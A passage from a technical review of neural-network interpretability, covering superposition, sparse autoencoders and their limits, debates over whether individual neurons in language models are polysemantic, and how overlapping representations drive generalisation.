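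Training may find a different solution even when a task suits a known construction. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained networks on the all-pairs AND task, and the networks learned dense circuits instead of small random subsets. *Computation in superposition: two handcrafted models* describes a network trained to recognise valid pairs of first names and surnames. The network partly used the predicted shared mechanism, but some of its neurons followed a strategy that needs no superposition. In its pure form, that strategy can memorise any number of name pairs with two neurons.

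None of these networks is a language model, and language models are not trained on squared or fourth-power error. The evidence from language models is indirect. Hänni and colleagues point to earlier experiments on GPT-2 in which small changes to an activation barely affected the output, which may mean that later layers correct errors. They call this weak evidence because other mechanisms could have the same effect.

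## Recovering features from a trained model

In the toy networks, researchers knew the full list of features and could check every direction against it. Nobody has such a list for a language model, or knows how long it would be. Since 2023, the main tool for finding candidate features has been the sparse autoencoder, which applies the idea Arora and colleagues used on word vectors to a language model's activations.

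### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers run the language model on a large amount of text and save the activation vectors from one layer. They then train a second, much simpler network to rebuild each vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list, called a dictionary. For an activation $h$ and a dictionary with $n$ entries, the calculation has three steps:

1. The encoder gives each entry a value, $a_i = \text{ReLU}(e_i \cdot (h - c) + b_i)$. Most of these values should be zero.
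2. The decoder adds up the entries' directions $g_i$, which have length 1, to get $\hat h = c + \sum_i a_i g_i$.
3. The loss compares the result with the original and adds a charge for every active entry:

$$L = \lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i a_i$$

Training adjusts $e_i$, $b_i$, $g_i$ and $c$, but the researchers choose $n$ and $\lambda$. The second term in the loss makes the code sparse but slightly less accurate. If an entry should have the value 2 and $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss $(2-a)^2 + 0.1a$ is lowest at $a = 1.95$, so the autoencoder slightly underestimates the entry. A common variant, TopK, drops the second term and keeps the $k$ largest values.

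Some search algorithms find sparse codes better than an autoencoder does. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) still preferred the autoencoder, partly because a stronger algorithm might recover features that the model cannot read. The autoencoder's encoder, which has one matrix and a ReLU, is only about as powerful as the model's own feed-forward layers.

After training, a person or another language model labels each entry by reading texts on which it is active, at both high and low values, and writing a description. Researchers then check whether the description predicts the entry's activity on new text, and whether changing the entry's value changes the model's output as the description suggests. The second check is an independent test because the autoencoder never uses the model's output during training.

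### From one layer to Claude 3 Sonnet

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons in its feed-forward block. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries on 8 billion activation vectors, and examined one with 4,096 entries most closely.

One entry responded to Arabic script. Such text made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the entry was active, and 98% of those on which it was highly active. Deleting the entry lowered the probability of the correct next token in Arabic text, and fixing it at its maximum changed the model's output to fit the entry's label. No single neuron was equivalent to the entry, and the neuron with the closest matching activity responded to a mixture of non-English languages.

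The researchers chose that example because it was easy to test, so one of them also scored a wider sample without knowing whether each item was a neuron or a dictionary entry. A score above 8 meant the item was quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for the dictionary entries and 0 for the neurons.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. They trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on a token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

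One entry was active on errors in computer code, such as a variable called "right" misspelled "rihgt" in Python, C or Scheme, or a division by zero. It was not active on the same misspelling in walking directions. When Templeton and colleagues set this entry to three times its usual maximum while the model read a correct program, the model predicted an error message. When they set it to a large negative value on a faulty program, the model predicted the output the program would have produced without the fault.

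When a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge was set to ten times its maximum activation, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

Values this extreme show how a direction can affect the output, but not necessarily how it does in ordinary use. Deleting entries at their normal values tests their ordinary effect better. For the prompt "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels", Templeton and colleagues deleted each active entry in turn and measured the change in the probability of "sad" relative to "happy". The entries with the largest effects were one for wanting to be alone and one for sadness. Entries for the word "alone" and for the "be" in "want to be" were more active on average than the one for sadness, but deleting them had less effect.

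### More directions than dimensions

Bricken and colleagues chose the size of their dictionary, 4,096 directions for 512 neurons, and the loss can favour extra entries even when the layer has no superposition. The dictionary's size is therefore not direct evidence of superposition.

Take the coloured shapes from earlier, with four colours and four shapes on eight perpendicular directions. An accurate dictionary has eight entries. A red circle activates two of them at a value of 1 each, which adds $2\lambda$ to the loss. Now give the autoencoder sixteen entries. It can use one for each combination, with the direction

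$$g_{\text{red circle}} = \frac{w_{\text{red}} + w_{\text{circle}}}{\sqrt2}$$

A red circle then activates a single entry with value $\sqrt2$, which reconstructs the activation just as well and incurs a penalty of only $1.41\lambda$. The autoencoder learns sixteen directions in eight dimensions, although the layer represents eight features that don't overlap.

A dictionary could learn combinations of features at any scale. About 12 million entries in the largest Claude dictionary were active at least once. A layer with 5,000 perpendicular features has about 12.5 million pairs, so the count alone doesn't show whether the layer uses superposition or the dictionary is full of combinations.

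The size of the dictionary affects which concepts get their own entries. Templeton and colleagues compared how often cities, animals, foods and chemical elements occur in text with whether each had its own entry. A concept was more likely than not to have one if its frequency was above a threshold slightly below one divided by the number of live entries. By this rule, a dictionary needs about a billion live entries to include a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens. The model may still represent a concept that has no entry through a combination of others, such as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" for New York City.

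Bricken and colleagues were agnostic about whether models are composed of features or features are just a convenient description. Their results show that a layer carries many specific distinctions that are hard to see in single neurons, and that some of the directions they found affect the output. Superposition would explain this well, but the number of overlapping features is still unknown.

### Split and absorbed features

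Larger dictionaries often divide an entry from a smaller one into several, which Bricken and colleagues call feature splitting. Their dictionary of 512 entries had one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. Their dictionary of 4,096 had three. One responded mainly to letters and another to digits, because the tokeniser usually merges adjacent digits into one token, so a single-digit token is unlikely to be followed by another digit. The third puzzled them until they found that it responded to base64 strings that encode ordinary text. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a single entry for San Francisco in the smallest dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the largest.

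Bricken and colleagues suggest that there is an ideal list of very specific features, many of them close together, and that a small dictionary summarises neighbouring ones. If so, the exact choice of $n$ matters less than it seems. The base64 example supports their suggestion, since each of the three entries follows a rule that is useful for prediction. But the coloured shapes example shows that a dictionary can also lower its loss by splitting features into combinations that the model never treats as units, and the labels alone are not enough to tell the two kinds of split apart.

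Absorption is harder to notice. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) describes it as a result of hierarchy between features, as with "animal" and "dog". It again occurs because the loss favours fewer active entries. Suppose the two features have perpendicular directions of length 1. Every text about a dog activates both, so an accurate dictionary incurs a sparsity penalty of $2\lambda$. If the autoencoder replaces the "dog" direction with the combined direction of "animal" and "dog", the penalty falls to $1.41\lambda$ and the "animal" entry stays at zero for dogs. Researchers who see cats, horses and birds among that entry's active examples will label it "animal", but anyone who uses it to detect animals will miss every dog.

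The Arabic entry had a gap like this. It did not activate on several instances of the prefix "al-", and a different Arabic entry was active on exactly those instances.

### The part that dictionaries miss

Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked, but Templeton and colleagues found entries for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. Larger dictionaries also waste more of their entries. In a sample of 10 million tokens, about 2% of entries in the smallest dictionary were never active, compared with 65% in the largest.

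Researchers measure how much of the model's behaviour a dictionary preserves by replacing the real activations with the rebuilt ones and seeing how much worse the next-token predictions get. Bricken and colleagues compared this with how much worse the predictions get when the feed-forward layer's output is set to zero. By that measure, a dictionary with 4,096 entries preserved 79% of the layer's contribution, and one with 131,072 entries preserved 94.5%.

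The percentage of loss recovered can make a dictionary look better than it is in a larger model, where setting a whole residual stream to zero is catastrophic. Suppose the loss is normally 2.0, rises to 10.0 with the activations set to zero, and is 2.4 with the rebuilt ones. The dictionary has recovered 95% of the loss, but an increase from 2.0 to 2.4 makes a language model much worse. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, proposed measuring the damage in training compute instead. He estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time usually made a model about as good as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute.

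Leo Gao, who had worked on large sparse autoencoders, largely agreed and called the usual percentages misleadingly big. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, also thought the point was right, but noted that the conversion is difficult because it depends on a scaling curve that is hard to find for most models. He guessed that sparse autoencoders could be useful despite their errors. That is plausible for finding out whether a model represents a concept, but much less so for showing that it does not, because the concept could be in the part that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct.

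### Random networks and random directions

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that interpretability is prone to false findings, since several of its methods give plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. Using standard statistics, they found brain regions that seemed to respond to human emotions, because they had run many tests without correcting for chance results. The paper recommends testing each explanation of a network against explicit alternatives.

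Bricken and colleagues compared their one-layer model with a version whose weights they had shuffled. The dictionary from the shuffled version had many entries for single tokens, but the others were hard to interpret. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, repeated the comparison on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK autoencoders, with 32 active entries per token, on the original models and on versions with random weights.

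For 100 entries in each dictionary, a language model wrote a description of the entry and used it to predict which tokens in new texts the entry was active on. The descriptions predicted this about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones, especially in the larger models. As a control, Heap and colleagues replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token appeared, which reduced the predictions to close to chance.

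Most entries in the random networks responded to one token or a handful, while those in the trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as we'd expect if those layers represent more abstract properties. Heap and colleagues suggest that text already has a sparse structure and that random layers largely preserve it. On this view the autoencoder describes both networks correctly, but the automatic score is misleading because an entry for the word "span" can score as highly as one for errors in code. A high average score is therefore poor evidence of learned features.

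A different baseline randomises the dictionary and leaves the language model unchanged. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports results from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B for some autoencoders whose decoder directions were frozen at, or kept close to, their random starting values, and for others with a frozen encoder. All remained competitive with fully trained autoencoders on the standard measures.

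Full training may also move an autoencoder's directions very little. In one type of autoencoder, most directions had barely moved from their initial values after 10% of the training steps, although reconstruction quality had already levelled off. Two runs with different random seeds would have quite different dictionaries at that point, even if they reconstructed the activations equally well.

An autoencoder with frozen directions can still learn when each entry should be active, because its encoder can change. An entry's label can therefore be accurate even though its direction is arbitrary. The property is then readable, in the sense used earlier, but nobody has identified its direction.

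Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer from a different random seed and gave it its own dictionary. For the Arabic, Hebrew, DNA and base64 entries in the first dictionary, they found counterparts in the second whose activity correlated with the originals at 0.85 to 0.92. This shows that both transformers contain information that supports these distinctions. But correlated activity doesn't show that the directions are right, and the team picked these four entries because they were easy to analyse. The interventions are better evidence that the directions are right, and they would be more convincing if entries from trained dictionaries controlled the output more precisely than entries with frozen directions.

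### Tests with known features

Researchers know the true features when they use artificial data. Earlier tests with such data often had fewer than ten independent features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a benchmark with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, of which about 34 are active at a time. Some features tend to occur together, and 10,880 of the features form hierarchies in which a specific feature can be active only if its more general parent is. Activations are constructed as sums of feature directions, so the linear hypothesis holds exactly.

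They trained five types of autoencoder with 4,096 entries each, because real dictionaries probably also have fewer entries than the model has features. None recovered the features perfectly. The Matryoshka autoencoder found the best features but was poor at rebuilding activations. It has to rebuild them several times, first using only the start of its dictionary and then using longer and longer parts, which encourages it to put general concepts first.

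Another type, Matching Pursuit, picks its entries one at a time, choosing whichever best fits what is still unexplained. It reconstructed the activations well, but partly by fitting the interference between overlapping features instead of learning the features. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence of a good dictionary, even when the data has exactly the structure the method assumes.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that several of these patterns also appear in language models. They treat the benchmark as a minimum requirement, because a method that fails under such favourable conditions is unlikely to work on a real model. Passing is weaker evidence that a method will work on one. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, for example, TopK autoencoders recovered features well in simpler artificial tests but had no clear advantage over their frozen versions on Gemma's activations.

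### From directions to sentences

Even with a good dictionary, researchers must interpret hundreds of active entries per token. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the list of entries with ordinary text. One copy of the language model receives an activation in place of a token and writes a description of it. A second, shortened copy estimates the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the first copy for descriptions that lead to accurate estimates.

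Both copies first train on text summaries, because without this step the descriptions are nonsense. After this step, the reconstructions explain 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and after the full training they explain 60–80%. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the descriptions' ordinary meaning rather than in a private code that only looks like English, which the two copies could in principle develop.

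The descriptions helped explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. They mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and suggested that the model had identified the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

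Individual statements in a description are less reliable. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Claims are true more often when they concern the general theme rather than details, or when they recur at several neighbouring tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also edited descriptions and steered the model with the difference between the activations rebuilt from the original and edited versions. When they used this method to replace one planned rhyme with another, it worked about half the time.

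A description in words doesn't identify feature directions or count them, so this method can't show how much superposition a model has. The same limit applies to the Jacobian lens, another Anthropic tool, which uses one matrix per layer to convert activations into related words. The October edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) presents an improved version that discards noisy data when building each matrix.

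For safety work, a rough but readable account may be more useful than a complete list of directions. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-standing goal of breaking models into components and explaining how they interact. The team now focuses on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model's written reasoning doesn't reveal. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

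Researchers still use sparse autoencoders, and Anthropic's researchers were developing new variants in June 2026. But in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata disputes the reason for training them, arguing that researchers can understand most neurons directly.

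## Whether individual neurons are mixed

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because they couldn't make sense of neurons one at a time. In 2022, contributors to Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread described polysemantic neurons as a major obstacle to interpretability and thought the problem "especially severe" in transformer language models. In 2023, the median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. The same year, OpenAI researchers used language models to explain neurons and found only about 1.7% of them interpretable by their most generous measure.

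Several groups studied neurons again in 2026 and reached much more favourable conclusions, partly because they had better tools and partly because they asked different questions about each neuron.

The neurons themselves have also changed. Llama and Qwen models use gated neurons, which multiply two readings of the residual stream $x$:

$$a = \text{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x), \qquad \text{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

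SiLU is a smooth version of ReLU, so the first factor acts as a gate that is nearly shut when $g \cdot x$ is very negative. The second factor can have either sign, so a gated neuron can be strongly positive on some texts and strongly negative on others. Researchers call these its two poles. In both cases the neuron adds $a\,w$ to the residual stream, where $w$ is its fixed output vector.

### One main job, with offshoots

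Cammarata started the OpenAI project and also worked on the image models that first made polysemantic neurons famous. The best-known of these neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In the last layer of InceptionV1, the image network that early researchers studied most, almost no neurons were easy to interpret.

Cammarata now attributes the mixing to the network's architecture. With later architectural improvements, and no change to its size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. The smaller ones had neurons for coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. If a shortage of neurons caused the mixing, we'd expect the smallest networks to combine unrelated things, so this is good evidence against superposition as the explanation in this family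 of image networks.

For language models, the evidence comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the poles do mainly one job, though many also have minor offshoots. About 7% do two related jobs, and Cammarata can't yet explain the other 2–4%.

The offshoots are supposed to explain why neurons look more mixed than they are. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think its inputs were unrelated. Cammarata calls this pattern recursive generalization.

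The 90% figure depends on several choices about what to count. If each pole is described separately, a neuron with unrelated jobs at its positive and negative poles counts as two clean poles. Including weaker activations also widens a neuron's apparent job. For example, a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata acknowledges that the figure changes with such thresholds and treats it as a rough indication. But a chain of offshoots can connect many things in hindsight. In a more convincing test, judges would try to distinguish the groupings of real neurons from random ones without being told which were which.

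Other definitions make neurons look much more mixed. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) counts a neuron as polysemantic if it is among the 30% most strongly active for more than one class of text. In GPT-2, the top neurons for positive and negative IMDB film reviews overlapped by more than 60%, compared with the 30% expected by chance. But because both classes are film reviews, a neuron that responds only to actors' names could easily be in both groups and count as polysemantic.

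*NeuronScope* (2026) sorts the texts that activate a neuron into clusters and explains each cluster separately. For one neuron, it finds a cluster for causation and another for the use of prepositions. Some readers would count these as two functions, while others would look for a connection between them. Ambiguous words raise a similar problem. A neuron that responds to every sense of "bank" has one function if it is treated as recognising a word, but several if it is treated as recognising meanings. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that word identity confounds measures of superposition for this reason.

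### Strong and weak activations

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model divides its feed-forward blocks into smaller blocks called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. On every token, they kept the 320 strongest activations among the 4,096 neurons in a layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the loss by 2.9%.

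They then traced which earlier neurons drove each neuron and which later neurons used its output. They grouped these small circuits by function and called each group a mode. Most neurons had a single mode, or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. For instance, a neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for "Tornado". Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

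AI agents also wrote a description of each neuron they studied, which the researchers tested in three ways:

- **Detection:** given the description, a judge model could tell passages on which the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy.
- **Simulation:** activations predicted from the description, token by token, undid 73% of the damage from deleting the neuron, measured against the most that could be restored.
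- **Writing:** text written from the description made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The simulation result is the most informative, although it covers only high activations. Random text is an easy comparison, because even a vague description such as "American geography" would separate passages about Colorado from most other writing. Producing a record activation shows that the description captures what activates the neuron most strongly, but the neuron could still respond to something else at lower activations.

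Most of the influence that Tigges and colleagues measured came from activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd, so their conclusions apply mainly to this range. The weak activations they removed do have some effect. Removing them raised loss by 2.9%, which may be more significant than it sounds. If the original loss were 2.0, it would rise by about 0.06, and as Bushnaq pointed out for autoencoders, small increases in loss can correspond to a lot of training compute.

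Rare firing also doesn't prove that a neuron is unmixed. In the toy models, rare features were the ones that shared dimensions. A neuron that fires strongly on 3% of tokens could respond to many unrelated features that each occur once in 100,000 tokens. The evidence against such mixing comes from the modes and descriptions, while the 92.2% figure mostly shows how few neurons matter on each token.

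**Larger models.** That figure also comes from only one model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. The models had between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. In all four families of dense models, which have no experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed per token rose about twentyfold:

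| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

These counts show that a complete account of one prediction may have to cover hundreds of thousands of neurons, even if each has a clear description. They are not enough to conclude that the neurons in large models are mixed.

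The study also found that the Qwen3.6 result may look unusually clean partly because Tigges and colleagues left one expert untouched, as it is always on. If we count that expert's neurons, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons rather than 7.8%. Ranking all the neurons together lowers the share needed to 12%.

The other reason is that the router may sort tokens by type before they reach any expert neuron. In two other mixture-of-experts models, grouping the same tokens with a standard clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective as grouping them by expert did. inneratom-ai had not yet repeated this check on Qwen3.6, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

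**Unusual text.** In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that the choice of test texts limits what the Goodfire studies can show. People want to interpret models partly to anticipate surprising behaviour, which may occur on text unlike the usual samples. The post suggests testing models on gibberish, jailbreaks, system prompts, tokens known to cause strange behaviour, and prompts containing a new pattern that the model has to learn from context. It reports no experiments of its own. Still, if a neuron also responds to some very rare kind of text, a sample of ordinary text may never reveal it.

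### What a neuron adds

The evidence so far starts from the texts that make a neuron fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, concentrated instead on what the neuron contributes to the output. They interpreted neurons' output vectors with the Jacobian lens, which converts activations into related words, and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

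One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both in a question about password cracking, for the program John the Ripper, and in a question about the Gospels, for the author of the fourth Gospel. By the older standard, the neuron looks clearly mixed because it is active on two different topics, even though it adds the same word in both. An existing automatic description of when the neuron fires omitted "John".

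In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Each neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers.

The 1% figure measures something narrower than whether a neuron has one job. The "John" neuron gives later layers the same vector in both prompts, so other neurons have to supply the information about which John is meant. A researcher who used this neuron to detect religious text would get false alarms from discussions of computer security. The lens may also miss parts of an output vector that don't correspond to words.

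Neurons chosen for both their inputs and their outputs can still be useful detectors. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), such neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using these neurons to steer models worked about as well as using trained methods.

Neurons that each have one clear meaning can still represent something together. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. Similarly, in the eight-neuron code for coloured shapes, several neurons together represent a red circle, and each has a clear meaning.

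A single task may still need relatively few neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons that Llama 3.1 8B uses to make a verb agree with its subject. (This is not the Arora who studied word senses.) They used pairs of prompts such as "The parents", which needs "are", and "The parent", which needs "is". Harder prompts had another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars".

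Let $m(x)$ be the score of the correct verb minus the score of the wrong one. For each neuron with activation $v$, they estimated its contribution to that gap as

$$\big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}$$

where $x'$ is the prompt with the other form of the subject. A neuron gets a high value if its activation differs between the prompts and the gap is sensitive to it. To calculate the derivative, Arora, Wu and colleagues treated the model's nonlinear steps as linear around each prompt. They selected neurons using 300 pairs per task and evaluated them in the original model on 40 others.

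The evaluation kept the selected neurons and fixed all the others at their average values. Faithfulness measures how much of the gap survives:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m_{\text{none}}}{m_{\text{full}} - m_{\text{none}}}$$

Here $m_{\text{none}}$ is the gap when every neuron is fixed at its average. If the gap is 5 in the full model, 4.5 when only the circuit's neurons can vary, and 0 when no neurons can, faithfulness is 0.9. The opposite test fixes only the circuit's neurons at their averages, which should remove the gap.

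About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect results on both tests. A neuron that appears at two token positions counts as two. Circuits made from sparse-autoencoder features were no sparser.

The poor reputation of neurons seems to come partly from earlier comparisons, which often used the output of the whole feed-forward block, after the matrix that writes to the residual stream, rather than the neurons themselves. The axes of that output have no special status, and circuits built on them needed about 100 times as many units as circuits built on neurons.

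A small circuit shows that few neurons matter for one contrast in one kind of sentence, but the same 200 neurons could also take part in many unrelated circuits. This result therefore supports using neurons for circuit analysis more directly than it supports the claim that individual neurons aren't mixed.

### Mixing by accident

Unrelated features can end up on the same neuron even when a network has enough neurons to give each its own. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* and *Neurons Speak in Ranges* both cite Lecomte and colleagues for this result. The random weights at the start of training can leave a neuron close to several unrelated features, and the mixture can persist through training.

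Chance could produce such mixtures. Suppose each of 100 features is assigned at random to one of 1,000 neurons. There are 4,950 pairs of features, and each pair has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sharing a neuron, so we'd expect about five such pairs, even though at least 900 neurons would have no feature at all. Doubling the number of neurons would only halve the expected number of pairs that share one.

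This kind of mixing fits neither of the main explanations, because the network isn't short of neurons and the features that share a neuron don't have to be related. It could account for some of the neurons that Cammarata doesn't yet understand. Because mixing can arise this way, even a genuinely mixed neuron is weak evidence that a layer is short of neurons.

### Clean neurons, crowded stream

The dispute about neurons does not settle whether the residual stream uses superposition. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream of a well-trained model with no capacity to spare, but not in its neurons. She reasons that superposition is more necessary in the stream, and that using it everywhere would cause too much interference, with error correction probably not worthwhile. She also cites a result from Goodfire's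 VPD method, which found fewer active components in feed-forward blocks than there are neurons. Her claim remains a prediction, and Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) still describe neurons as polysemantic in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*.

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons each, or 458,752 in total, and they all write to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. A single layer has 3.5 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so even the output vectors within one layer can't all be perpendicular, whether or not each neuron has a single function.

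The bound from the toy models shows how much overlap is unavoidable. If we scale all the output vectors to length 1, the squared dot products between one vector and all the others must add up to at least

$$\frac{458{,}752 - 4{,}096}{4{,}096} = 111$$

on average. Spread evenly over all the other neurons, this would make a typical dot product only about 0.016 in size.

But overlap alone doesn't show superposition, because Shi and colleagues' definition also requires a readout that recovers the separate values. Suppose the neurons formed 4,096 groups of 112, where all the neurons in a group wrote along the same direction and the groups were perpendicular to one another. Each neuron's vector would have a dot product of 1 with 111 others and 0 with the rest, which gives the same total of 111. But the stream would contain only 4,096 separate values, each the sum of what one group had written,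 so no readout could recover which neuron in a group had been active.

Real models probably fall somewhere between these arrangements. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons per token, but its residual stream has only several thousand dimensions. If all those neurons' activations varied independently, no readout could recover them all from the final vector, which contains far fewer numbers. Many neurons must therefore add related information, or write values that later layers never need separately. To count the features the stream holds in superposition, researchers would have to identify them and show that their values can be recovered.

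Crowding also makes the connections between clean neurons harder to interpret. An earlier neuron's direct effect on one of a later neuron's two readings depends on their virtual weight, which is the dot product of the earlier neuron's output vector with the later neuron's input vector for that reading, $g$ or $u$. With so many vectors in one space, a neuron for French text might have a sizeable virtual weight to a neuron for ships merely because their vectors overlap.

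Turner and colleagues call such connections interference weights if they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. They point out that even a perfect list of features wouldn't remove them, because the features would still share the same narrow stream. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers found many virtual weights between features that were never active together across millions of tokens. These weights had no effect on how the model processed that text, but anyone reading the weights alone could mistake them for part of the computation.

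## How shared representations support generalisation

When vectors overlap, their nonzero dot product causes interference, but it also lets a model apply what it learns from one example to others.

### What one example teaches about another

Take a linear readout with weights $r$ and output $y = r \cdot h$. The derivative of $y_a$, the output on example $a$, with respect to $r$ is $h_a$. A training step on $a$ with learning rate $\eta$ therefore changes the weights by

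$$\Delta r = -\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial y_a}\,h_a$$

The new weights also change the output on every other example $b$ whose vector overlaps with $h_a$. Taking the dot product of $\Delta r$ with each vector gives

$$\frac{\Delta y_b}{\Delta y_a} = \frac{h_a \cdot h_b}{h_a \cdot h_a}$$

For vectors of length 1, this ratio is the cosine similarity. At a cosine of 0.8, $b$ receives 80% of the change in $a$, and at 0.05 it receives 5%.

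In their 1986 chapter, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart give the example of someone who learns that chimpanzees like onions and then thinks it more likely that gorillas do too. If the two animals' vectors have a cosine of 0.8, updating the readout to raise the chimpanzee's score for a fact also raises the gorilla's score by 80% as much. This is generalisation if the fact is true of both animals. If the new fact is that chimpanzees belong to the genus *Pan*, the same update causes interference, because gorillas belong to a different genus.

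Training on gorillas as well can correct the mistake, but this requires a larger weight change. To raise the chimpanzee's output by 1 without changing the gorilla's, $r$ has to move along the part of $h_a$ that is perpendicular to $h_b$. That part has length $\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$, so the weight change must be $1/0.6 = 1.67$ times as long as one that ignores the gorilla. If the training data doesn't include gorillas, nothing in training favours the longer change.

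In a language model, the same rule applies to the score of every token, because each row of the output matrix is a linear readout. Training also changes the earlier layers, and with them $h_a$ and $h_b$. For a small step on all the parameters at once, the dot product of the activations becomes a dot product of gradients:

$$\Delta y_b \approx -\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial y_a}\,\big(\nabla y_a \cdot \nabla y_b\big)$$

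### Learning attributes instead of cases

Suppose each case has 20 yes-or-no attributes, and the activation holds $+1$ or $-1$ for each along its own perpendicular direction. Two cases that agree on 18 attributes have a cosine of $(18-2)/20 = 0.8$, while two that agree on only half have a cosine of 0. Together the attributes describe $2^{20}$ cases, or about a million. If the right answer is a weighted sum of the attributes,

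$$y = c_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i x_i$$

then a readout has only $n + 1 = 21$ numbers to learn, and 21 well-chosen examples are enough to fix the answers for all the other cases. In a local code with one unit per case, every dot product between two cases is zero, so the readout has to learn a million answers separately.

Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003) applied this argument to language in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, there are $10^{50}$ possible sequences of ten words, so most sentences a model processes will not have appeared in its training data. They gave each word a learned vector, so that training on a sentence about a cat in a bedroom would also raise the probability of a similar sentence about a dog in a room.

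The argument fails when attributes interact. Suppose a sentiment readout is trained to score "good" as $+1$, "bad" as $-1$ and "not good" as $-1$. Swapping "good" for "bad" lowers the score by 2, so a weighted sum gives "not bad" a score of $-3$, although the phrase is mildly positive. A feed-forward layer can add a neuron for the combination, but the model then needs training examples of that combination. If every combination of $n$ binary attributes has its own unrelated answer, the model has to learn $2^n$ answers, and a shared code does not help.

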